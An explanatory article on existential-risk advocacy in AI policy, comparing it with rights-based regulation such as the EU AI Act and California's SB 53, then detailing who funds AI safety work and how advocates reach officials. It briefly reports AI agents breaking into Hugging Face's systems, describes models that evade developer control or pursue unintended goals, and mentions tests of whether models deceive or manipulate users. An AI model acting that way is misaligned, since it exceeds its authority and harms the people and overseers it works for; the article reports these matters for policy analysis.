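# Existential-risk advocacy in AI policy and its effect on rights-based regulation

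## What are existential-risk advocacy and rights-based regulation?

Existential-risk advocacy in AI policy is the organised effort to get governments to act on the danger that artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity or permanently disempower it. Advocates do research, advise officials, lobby, campaign in public and spend money on elections. Rights-based regulation starts from the legal rights of individuals and groups, such as equality, privacy and due process, and gives people affected by a system protection and some form of redress. Since about 2023, governments have listened to warnings of extinction. Critics charge that these warnings crowd out rights-based regulation, leaving rules against discrimination, surveillance and unaccountable automated decisions weaker than they would otherwise be.

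### Existential risk, catastrophic risk and present harm

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "existential risk" its usual meaning in 2002. *Existential Risks* applied the term to any risk whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Bostrom classes a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, as "endurable", however horrible, because humanity could eventually recover. He adds that such events could still be terminal for many individuals and for persecuted ethnic groups. Much of the later quarrel follows from that remark, because the destruction of a minority can fall below the threshold when judged by humanity's long-run prospects, whereas a lawyer who starts from rights sees it as exactly what must be prevented.

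In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Greaves (2023) lists outcomes that leave people alive but seem about as bad as extinction. They include a nuclear war after which advanced civilisation never returns, and a totalitarian regime that uses technology to control the whole world permanently. A definition limited to extinction would be simpler but would exclude these outcomes. Greaves also notes a practical difficulty, which is that people living just after such a takeover could not know it was permanent. Philosophers also dispute how bad extinction would be. It is easy to conclude that it would be enormously bad by adding up the welfare of everyone who will ever live. That conclusion follows less easily from views that count only effects on particular people, or that put the relief of suffering far above happiness.

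U.S. law defines existential risk more narrowly than Bostrom does. A 2022 statute in Title 6 of the U.S. Code (Domestic Security) limits "existential risk" to human extinction and uses "global catastrophic risk" for events that could significantly harm or set back civilisation worldwide. A permanent world dictatorship, which Bostrom counts as an existential risk, would therefore be only a global catastrophic risk under the statute.

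California's 2025 law on frontier models (the most capable general AI models at a given time), SB 53, sets a far lower threshold and does not use the word "extinction". *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's archive copy of the law, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

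Present harm means harm that AI already does to identifiable people, such as a job applicant whom a biased program screens out. It can be severe. During the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, US Vice President Kamala Harris spoke of a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, and asked, "is that not existential for her?" In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) interprets this as a question about whose safety the summit was meant to address.

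The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that the field should include all work to reduce harm from AI, including bias and privacy breaches, and judge each effort on its merits. They admit that AI safety researchers often talk and act as if only catastrophes counted. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 by keyword and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within either "safety" or "ethics". The split is less clean than that figure suggests, because 51% of the authors with at least two papers had used the vocabulary of both fields.

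### How the extinction worry reached governments

By 1960, Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, was worried that machines would become dominant. In a passage quoted by Wang, he wrote that this catastrophe drew nearer as machines came to operate "at a higher and higher psychological level". In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good added a mechanism. He argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a machine better than itself, which could then do the same. Good called this an intelligence explosion.

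From about 2000, Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, developed these ideas into a field of study. Harding and Kirk-Giannini set out the usual steps of their argument: as systems grow more capable, they will pursue longer-range goals without supervision; training can instil goals that its designers did not intend; and an agent with almost any long-range goal has a reason to accumulate resources, which brings it into conflict with people. The argument does not require the system to be malicious. Bostrom concluded that researchers must work out how to align a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, before anyone builds one. According to Roytburg and Miller, Yudkowsky holds that any superintelligence built by current methods would be uncontrollable and would lead to human extinction.

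Effective altruism brought people and, later, money to existential-risk advocacy. The movement tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. The movement came to focus on AI through expected value, the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. If the future could hold an enormous number of people, even a tiny cut in the chance of extinction has a higher expected value than almost anything else a donor could fund. Longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a leading moral priority, rests largely on that calculation. Many effective altruists came to rank AI risk first, and a good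 number went to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Two public statements then brought the worry into politics. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, but no pause followed. In May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) describes how quickly political leaders adopted similar language. In September the UK's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, told the UN General Assembly that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", repeating the Center's sentence almost word for word. The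 following January the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, spoke at Davos of an "existential threat". Druzin, who signed the Center's statement, and his colleagues stress that most of the experts who give such warnings do not call the outcome likely, but say that nobody can rule it out.

### How rights-based regulation grew

Rights-based regulation grew out of older laws that were not about AI. European countries began to pass data-protection laws in the 1970s, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, restricts fully automated decisions that have serious consequences for a person. Anti-discrimination law supplied another principle. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court held that an employer can violate the Civil Rights Act by using a seemingly neutral test that screens out Black applicants and does not measure fitness for the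 job. Applicants did not have to prove that the employer intended to discriminate, which makes the principle suitable for software, since software has no intent.

The White House applied these principles to AI in its 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which has no legal force. The Blueprint also has a safety principle, but Wang explains that it concerns harm in ordinary operation, including discrimination, and relies on independent audits and narrow use of data. In May 2024 the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI, which aims to keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Druzin and colleagues complain that neither the treaty nor the EU's AI Act addresses extinction, so each side accuses the other of neglect.

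The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the largest of these laws, but protecting rights is not its only aim. In Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy, Article 1 lists the working of the internal market and the uptake of AI alongside the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. According to AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), the European Commission's first proposal imposed requirements on companies but gave the people affected no individual rights or remedies. The version that Parliament approved in March 2024 included some. In BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer federation takes credit for one of them, the right to an explanation, arguing that people cannot challenge a decision without knowing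 the reasons for it.

### Both approaches in one law

The AI Act bans a short list of practices, including social scoring, the untargeted scraping of faces to build recognition databases, and most software that infers the emotions of workers or pupils. The next tier is "high-risk systems", which companies or authorities use in areas where AI can seriously affect safety or rights, such as hiring, credit or policing. Some other systems only have to meet transparency requirements.

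A separate chapter of the Act covers "general-purpose AI models", which can perform many tasks and which other firms can build into their products. Providers of the most capable models have extra duties because of "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risk to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The high-risk rules belong mainly to the rights-based tradition, while the systemic-risk rules, which resemble California's SB 53, come closer than anything else in EU law to what existential-risk advocates ask for.

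| | Existential-risk approach | Rights-based approach |
|---|---|---|
| Object of the rule | A model, whatever its eventual uses | A use, whatever model lies underneath |
| Who gets protection | Humanity, or the public at large | Identifiable people and groups |
| Evidence that triggers a duty | Signs of dangerous capability, such as computing power or test results | A sensitive use, an adverse decision or a pattern of unequal outcomes |
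| Enforcer | A central body: the EU's AI Office, California's Attorney General | National regulators, equality and data-protection bodies, courts |
| Remedy for an injured person | Usually none in the rule itself | Complaint and explanation; compensation under discrimination or data-protection law |

Evidence is the hardest of the five points to reconcile. There are no past cases of human extinction to study, so legislators rely on proxies. Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the EU presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26, and most of the duties in SB 53 apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that this covers about five to eight companies. Officials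 can count operations before a model has hurt anyone, but the count is only a rough guide to danger, and the EU Act requires the Commission to adjust the thresholds as algorithms and hardware improve. Rights-based rules can also be preventive, but they can draw on a record of familiar harms, such as discrimination in hiring.

### A hiring tool under both sets of rules

Suppose a software company builds a CV-screening tool on a frontier model and sells it to a bank. The tool ranks applicants, the bank's recruiters read from the top, and a woman near the bottom is rejected. The Act divides responsibility among three parties. The model's developer is the provider of a general-purpose model, the software company is the provider of a high-risk system, and the bank is its "deployer". The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* uses nearly the same example.

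The tool is high-risk even though recruiters can override its ranking. The AI Act Service Desk, the Commission's help service, reasons that the scores are still a primary input to the decision and could rank candidates of one gender or candidates with disabilities lower. A program that only schedules interviews is not high-risk, because it has no influence on who gets the job. The company that makes the ranking tool must manage risks, meet data quality standards, keep technical documentation and build in logging, according to *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties until December 2027.

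The Act also lets the applicant complain to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that polices products on sale. Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, she may also demand that the bank explain what part the tool played and the main elements of the decision. The GDPR's restriction on automated decisions would probably not help her if a recruiter really made the choice, but Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that the right to an explanation applies even when a person takes part in the decision. Neither a complaint nor an explanation brings her compensation, so she must sue for it under discrimination or data-protection law, where the bank's explanation might be her first piece of evidence.

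The model's developer has different duties. Article 55 of the Act, which the compliance guide *GPAI models* quotes, requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to evaluate it, test it adversarially, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office. In California, SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The developer must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. SB 53 lets employees who report dangers sue over retaliation and leaves remedies under other laws intact, but it creates no claim for people whom a model injures.

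None of this addresses the rejected applicant's case, because the model could pass every weapons test and still rank women below men. The tool could also treat every applicant fairly while running on a model that can plan a cyberattack. Wang similarly argued that a model could satisfy the Blueprint and fail SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, or the reverse.

The two halves of the Act are connected. Its definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights that can spread "at scale across the value chain", so a bias that one model carried into thousands of hiring tools might qualify, provided it was specific to the most advanced capabilities. Model providers must also give documentation to the firms that build on their models, and the maker of a hiring tool would need it. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches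 the market, whereas California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This is a serious gap in the Act for anyone who fears that a model might escape control inside the laboratory.

### What the advocates want

Advocates disagree about the remedy, and disclosure is among the more moderate proposals. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* supports SB 53 on the grounds that governments cannot respond to frontier risks unless developers reveal what their systems can do and how they manage the danger. California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the bill's sponsors. Other advocates also want outside checks. An earlier draft of the bill, analysed by the California State Assembly, would have required independent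 audits from 2030, but the enacted law only requires developers to describe how they use third parties.

Druzin and colleagues go further and argue that states already have a duty to regulate the risk of human extinction from AI. They base this duty on the right to life in human-rights law and the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not excuse inaction against irreversible harm.

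The most restrictive position is that nobody should build superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing it until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. Yudkowsky wants an international halt. The underlying disagreement is about whether testing can work. If tests reveal dangerous tendencies and developers can correct them, audits and disclosure make AI safer, but if Yudkowsky is right about current methods, a good test result is no reason to go ahead.

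## Who pays for existential-risk advocacy?

Most of the money behind existential-risk advocacy comes from a few technology fortunes. The largest belongs to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, who give mainly through Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Future of Life Institute, which called for the six-month pause in 2023, owes its size to a gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. But much of this money pays for technical research, and only part goes towards persuading governments.

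The table gives figures as of 1 November 2026 from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated comparison by Manifund, a small grant-making platform. Several of the figures are estimates.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | What the sums count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | For 2025, all published grants from its AI fund and its fund for global catastrophic risks |
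| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | An estimate; the foundation has published no list of these grants |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Mostly gifts that donors make on its advice; the 2026 sum comes from a hiring page that Longview later took down |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | For 2026, an upper limit that includes causes such as animal welfare |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100M | A target for money pooled from more than a dozen donors |
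| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Recommended gifts, some of which depend on other donors matching them |

Some of these funders give to one another or to the same intermediaries, so a grand total would count some dollars twice.

### The main funders and their policy grants

Coefficient Giving's own total for 2025 is lower than Manifund's because it covers less. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving's head of AI safety grants reports that the organisation committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (training people and starting organisations), up from $168 million in 2024. By September 2026 it was on track to commit over $1 billion in the year, and it had committed $352 million in August alone.

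Much of this funding has little to do with lobbying. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), technical safety research received $157 million in 2025. The largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went in 2026 to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research. The September announcement mentions a new head of AI policy work in Washington but gives no separate total for policy, so the best guide is individual grants. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* records $11.5 million over two years for that think tank, which works on AI standards, control of computing power and international agreements. Under its old name, Open Philanthropy, Coefficient Giving gave $2.32 million to Global Shield for advocacy on catastrophic risks and about $1.2 million to the Safe AI Forum for AI policy work. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking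 so far* describes grants made before the extinction statements of 2023 to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Wilson Center, both meant to improve the advice that governments get.

Tallinn's fund instead uses a panel of outside evaluators, who read the applications and each estimate how much good further money would do at each applicant. Tallinn states how far he wants to defer to each evaluator, software combines his answers with their estimates to propose a division of the money, and he can then adjust the result. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* gives a total of $34.3 million, of which about $9.7 million depended on grantees finding matching gifts elsewhere. The AI Policy Institute got $1.6 million and a technology and security centre at the RAND Corporation got $1.0 million. Encode ($516,000)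 and the Secure AI Project ($383,000), two of the three sponsors of California's SB 53, are also on the list.

The two biggest individual donors now fund some of the same grant programs. Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second donor to the fund in 2026. According to Manifund, Moskovitz supplied $29.0 million of a $63.1 million round and Tallinn supplied $34.1 million. Both men also helped fund the first round of Lightcone Commons, a newer grant platform that expected to distribute about $45 million.

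The Future of Life Institute both campaigns and makes grants. According to its *Finances*, it spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million in grants to other charities and $5.8 million on media and outreach. It had spent about $17 million the year before. Its public list of 2025 grants has only eight entries, which total $7.1 million by Manifund's count, and its accounts do not itemise the rest.

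The Future of Life Institute's audited *Financial Statements* report that one donor supplied 99% of its revenue in 2025. They also record $45.2 million from the Lightcone Foundation (a separate organisation from Lightcone Commons), a related non-profit whose board includes the institute's executive director. The institute describes part of Buterin's gift as an endowment, so most of this money probably came from earlier donations and was moved between sister organisations. InfluenceWatch reports that the cryptocurrency Buterin donated was worth $665.8 million when he gave it in 2021, whereas BingX's *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute* reports that selling the tokens raised about $500 million.

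Longview and Founders Pledge mostly move other people's money. Longview designs giving plans for people who can donate at least $1 million a year. It directed over $75 million in 2025 across all its causes, and its Frontier AI Fund supported 18 organisations in its first nine months. Founders Pledge, a charity for entrepreneurs who promise part of their wealth, is much smaller in this field. *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) lists five Founders Pledge grants totalling a little over $1 million. FAR.AI, a research group, got $500,000 to develop tests of whether models manipulate people. The EU's AI Office needs these tests for enforcement. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, got $100,000 for polling and press work to defend the UK's AI safety institutions against political neglect.

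### Charities, lobbying arms and media projects

US tax law divides these organisations by what they may do in politics. Donors to a section 501(c)(3) charity can deduct their gifts from their taxable income, but the charity may do only limited lobbying and may not support or oppose candidates. A section 501(c)(4) "social welfare" organisation may lobby for its cause without limit and do some election work, but its donors get no deduction. Lobbying here means urging legislators or the public to back or reject particular legislation. A balanced study of policy options usually falls outside this definition, so a think tank can influence a law without legally lobbying for it.

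Some groups run both a charity and a separate lobbying organisation. The Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement in 2023, is a charity, and its Action Fund does the lobbying. The recommendations in Tallinn's 2025 funding round were $772,000 for the Action Fund and $289,000 for the charity, though the charity had already won a fast preliminary grant of about $434,000. The distinction also affects funders, because a private foundation may not earmark a grant for lobbying. Manifund reports that the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, an effective-altruist fund that closed in August 2026, blamed the closure partly on institutional friction over grants to individuals, businesses and "policy-adjacent work".

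Funders also spend heavily on training. In 2025 Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact, which runs courses in AI safety, a three-year grant of $25.6 million. BlueDot has since made more than 1,200 small grants of its own, worth $9.2 million in total. Coefficient has also supported the Horizon fellowships, which place technology specialists in US government offices. Training is advocacy only in a loose sense, since graduates may do anything afterwards, but it affects which AI experts are available to ministries and legislators' offices.

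Funders also support journalism, online content and coordination between organisations. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which trains and supports reporters, was listed for $783,000 in Tallinn's 2025 round. The Future of Life Institute pays creators of online videos and other content about AI, and in September 2026 it asked for material on loss of control and on what it calls the industry's "race-to-replace". Founders Pledge gave $301,600 to Future Matters, a Berlin non-profit that runs coordination groups for roughly 130 organisations working on AI policy and biosecurity. The grant was meant to help them respond together to the next big model release, because after Anthropic released Claude Mythos they had duplicated one another's work and contradicted one another in public.

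### Rights funding and industry lobbying

Foundations interested in civil rights and democracy have also pooled money for AI, but less of it. In October 2025 ten of them, including the Ford, MacArthur and Packard foundations, announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million commitment. The Packard Foundation lists a $2.3 million contribution, intended to give civil society more say in how AI develops. Spread evenly, the $500 million comes to $100 million a year, less than a third of what Coefficient alone committed to AI safety in 2025 and about a tenth of its pace in 2026.

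That comparison is rough, with errors in both directions. Humanity AI covers education, culture and work as well as democracy, so not all of it is rights funding. The comparison also leaves out whatever civil-liberties groups spend on AI from their general budgets, which may be a lot, since a lawsuit over a biased hiring tool can be funded from an ordinary discrimination budget. Close to half of Coefficient's 2025 figure is for technical research, such as studies of deception in language models, rather than political advocacy.

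The two sources of funding also overlap somewhat. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $450,000 for dialogues among scientists on AI risk, and the 2026 part came from the foundation's programme on democracy and rights. Tallinn's fund, in turn, has a Fairness Track with its own evaluators. In 2025 they recommended $1.8 million in grants, about 5% of the round and less than the fund had expected. They recommended $170,000 for a responsible-AI laboratory at Cornell University, but their largest recommendation, $318,000, was for the Centre for the Governance of AI, which has ties to the existential-risk community. In the 2026 round the track's share rose to $8.0 million, or about 13%.

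Companies report their lobbying under separate rules. In the United States, Meta disclosed about $24 million of federal lobbying in 2024, and OpenAI $1.76 million. In Brussels, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor corporate influence, put the digital industry's annual lobbying spending at €151 million in 2025. These sums cover all the companies' lobbying, including on tax and privacy, but omit most advertising and gifts to think tanks. They are more comparable to the budget of an advocacy group's lobbying arm than to the billion dollars that Coefficient expected to commit in 2026. Tallinn's $772,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund is about 3% of Meta's federal total. That is one donor's contribution to one group and excludes election spending, but it suggests why advocates don't recognise themselves in descriptions of their enormous wealth.

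### Ties to AI companies

Several of the same funders were early investors in Anthropic. Tallinn led its first large investment round, worth $124 million, in May 2021. Anthropic also named Moskovitz, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research as investors when it announced the round. The centre is now called Macroscopic. Schmidt's foundation, Schmidt Sciences, funds academic work on AI safety.

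Open Philanthropy also has personal ties to AI companies. Holden Karnofsky, one of its co-founders, joined OpenAI's board in 2017, when Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, then a pure non-profit, $30 million. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and joined Anthropic himself in 2025. Wikipedia's article on Coefficient Giving still lists him as a board member.

The next group of donors will have a more direct stake. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic executives and likely to be one of two main channels for the wealth released if Anthropic and OpenAI list on the stock market. The other is the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large share of OpenAI. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe put the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders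 and employees at about $370 billion. Giving away 10% a year would provide $37 billion for all causes, less than a tenth of American giving. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that his organisation was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that nobody could know how much of this money would reach it.

TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* describes how funding could affect scrutiny of AI companies. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI called in two outside groups to investigate. One was Redwood Research, which had won a grant of about $36.6 million from Coefficient the previous November. Coefficient's money has so far come overwhelmingly from Facebook shares, so Redwood had no obvious financial reason to go easy on OpenAI. But if future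 grants come from AI shares, a crash in those shares would cut the budget for checking AI companies, and TNW worries that this could happen just when the case for checking them had become stronger. A donor with most of her wealth in Anthropic stock also gains or loses from the rules her grantees propose.

Funders have different rules about accepting money from, or holding shares in, AI companies. The Future of Life Institute refuses money from any AI company. Astralis also refuses money from employees of the major ones, which would exclude most of the new Anthropic donors. Coefficient announced a narrower policy in October 2026, which Manifund describes. When Coefficient and Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, invest in for-profit AI or biosecurity companies, they will by default give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that they have no financial interest in companies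 their policy grants might affect. The policy doesn't cover the holdings of people who donate through Coefficient.

### What concentrated funding can show about independence

A single dominant donor has power over an organisation, because losing that donor could close it, but this doesn't show that the donor has used the power. The Future of Life Institute is a good example of how a donor's percentage of funding can mislead. Buterin, its dominant donor, gave the money without conditions and, according to the institute, has no role in its decisions. In March 2026 he publicly distanced himself from its work. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation* (2026) reports him as saying that his gift did not mean he endorsed all its policies, and BingX adds that he objected to its move from a broad agenda on existential risk towards cultural and political advocacy on AI.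 The institute carried on, since it already had the money. Its independence from Buterin also means that hardly anyone outside its own circle can discipline it by withholding funds.

Staff at a group that must reapply for funding in two or three years have a reason to avoid offending Coefficient, even if nobody at Coefficient ever asks for anything. Outsiders would find it very hard to tell if a cautious director had decided not to publish a report. Agreement between a funder and a grantee is weak evidence of influence, because funders tend to choose people who already share their concerns. Better evidence would be a group that changed its position after receiving a grant, or lost its funding after disagreeing with the funder.

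Tallinn's list gives some reason to doubt that groups with the same donor take the same position on policy. In 2025 it included $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and which wants a halt to superintelligence research. It also included the Secure AI Project, which sponsored a disclosure law, and $777,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-wing think tank. Funders seem to have more influence over which subjects people work on. Project Tailwind, Coefficient's 2026 call for new organisations, automatically filters out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI, so it would exclude a study of welfare algorithms.

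The small size of the field also creates conflicts of interest. Two of the evaluators on the Main Track of Tallinn's 2025 round, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, held the top posts at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Nearly all of the institute's money came through the Freedom Track, on which neither of them sat, so there is no sign in the published figures that they awarded it a large sum. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that many of its staff have close personal ties to organisations that benefit from its grants. Staff must disclose friendships, romantic relationships and former employers, and the legal team can bring in another reviewer or reassign the grant. Coefficient also discourages staff from joining grantees' boards.

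More broadly, the funders argue that the alternatives to philanthropy are worse. Berger says that governments move too slowly to build expertise in AI safety, and says of the companies that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". He says Redwood would not exist without philanthropy. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that donors can take risks because they do not have to justify themselves to voters or shareholders. In his annual letter, Berger also warns his staff against treating grantees "almost like subcontractors". Faster grantmaking makes it harder for outsiders to check whether staff follow that advice. Since Coefficient simplified its procedures, a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it.

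## How do the advocates reach policymakers?

Existential-risk advocates reach policymakers by putting their ideas into a form that officials can use and by helping people who know those ideas get jobs in or near government. In Washington, the best-documented route is the Horizon fellowship, which pays technology specialists to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. In London, people who took the extinction warnings seriously advised Rishi Sunak's government in 2023, and some of them later ran a new state institute. There is good evidence that the advocates gained access in both capitals, but it is much harder to show that a particular decision would have gone differently without them.

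### How the community makes its ideas usable

In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed, who studies technology and society at the University of California, Los Angeles, and four colleagues treat the AI safety community as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the work began in 2022 because a small, tight-knit group she had known as a student was suddenly receiving a great deal of money. Much of it came from the FTX Future Fund, the short-lived charity of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, whom a jury later convicted of fraud.

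The researchers started from the Future Fund's grants and looked at who did the work and where they came from. In *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed describes going through the job board of 80,000 Hours, an effective-altruist careers service, and interviewing people in the field, most of whom struck her as very earnest. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) classifies the study as an ethnography. The study identifies four mechanisms by which the community grows and spreads its ideas.

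Career advice and web forums bring people into the field. 80,000 Hours ranks problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are, and its job board directs readers to jobs at AI companies and in the UK government. On the forums, researchers post work without peer review, and others build on it within days. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that working on alignment professionally is not enough to join one of them, the AI Alignment Forum. Applicants must first win the trust of existing members, for instance by posting good work on its sister site, LessWrong. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, worries that such a small circle can mistake groupthink for truth.

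Forecasting expresses concern about existential risk in numbers. Participants give dates and probabilities for events such as the arrival of AI that matches human ability, and websites or surveys combine the answers. An official can put "a 10% chance by 2030" in a briefing more easily than a philosophical argument. But nobody can check a probability of extinction against results the way they can check a forecast about next year's models.

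Researchers turn parts of the worry about existential risk into experiments, such as tests of whether a model will deceive its user. But when Navaie coded ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its central claim, although nine discussed their own limitations seriously. Navaie coded the papers alone, and the sample is so small that the true share of independently checked papers could be as high as 28%.

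Prize competitions attract outsiders. In 2022 the Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its estimates of the danger from advanced AI. Sceptics could enter, but they had to frame their arguments as reasons to raise or lower the fund's probabilities. Ordinary grants also drew in some academics. Ahmed told Hendrix that computer science professors who took Future Fund money to get out of a semester's teaching often saw it as just another grant and did not look into the ideas behind it.

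Ahmed is a critic of the community, and the study starts from a funder's list, so it will find people who have funding. It describes how the community produces and circulates claims but does not trace any one claim into a law. Ahmed also considers the community's methods ordinary. The community has set up its own philanthropies, think tanks and polling organisations and sends their results to journalists and officials, as other interest groups have done for decades.

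Pi, Turkay and Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2025), in *Interactive AI and Human Behavior*, asked a workshop of 13 people, four of them from regulators, why officials liked these products. Participants gave three reasons. Officials like quantitative evidence, and the safety community supplies test scores. They like proposals they can carry out, such as requiring developers to pay people to attack a model before release. They also prefer adding to existing rules, for example by widening a testing standard, to creating a new regime. Pi and colleagues allow that existing excitement about existential risk may also have helped.

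A small workshop held in Britain, mostly attended by people with British ties, is weak evidence, and nobody there compared proposals that succeeded with ones that failed. But an older paper, *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), supports the same conclusion. It borrows from political science a list of conditions under which expert groups persuade governments. The issue should be uncertain and prominent, and the experts should know the decision-makers and get involved early, while the matter is still technical. It also helps if they have respected data, goals that fit existing institutions, and more unity than their competitors. Most of this was true of AI safety in 2023, when ChatGPT had just made AI a pressing subject and few politicians had settled views on it.

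Measurement cannot be the whole explanation, though. Bias researchers also produce numbers, such as the error rates of face recognition for different skin colours, and began doing so years before governments tested models for weapons knowledge. Pi and colleagues point to a difference in organisation. They write that researchers who study how people behave around AI tend to approach policymakers through isolated projects, without a shared strategy.

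### How a Horizon fellow gets to Washington

The Horizon Institute for Public Service grew out of a hiring problem that its co-founder Remco Zwetsloot describes in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). In 2019 he was recruiting staff for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Engineers with no policy experience seemed risky to hire, so it was easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. Zwetsloot thought government was losing good people this way. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) incubated a fellowship to bring them into government, and Horizon later became a separate non-profit.

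Applicants to the Horizon Fellowship need to know a technology well but don't need a background in policy. *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, a notice on the effective altruism movement's website, mentions engineers, historians, lawyers and doctors among past fellows. The fellowship has separate tracks for the executive branch, Congress and think tanks. Zwetsloot says Horizon looks for people willing to live on a public salary in the long run, because it wants them to stay.

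Fellows then go through training, which for the 2026 group ran part-time and online from January to March. Horizon's notice on Rise, an opportunities site, lists lessons on how the federal government works and on the policy debates about AI and biosecurity, along with practice in writing policy memos. The course ended with a weekend in Washington, where fellows met dozens of policy specialists.

In April and May, Horizon introduces each fellow to possible hosts. Both sides discuss what they need, and either can say no. Most fellows get more than one offer, and PCDN's *2026 Horizon Fellowship* gives the placement rate as 100%. Fellows usually start work in the summer and stay for a year or two. They can also spend one year in a think tank and the other in Congress or an agency, in either order.
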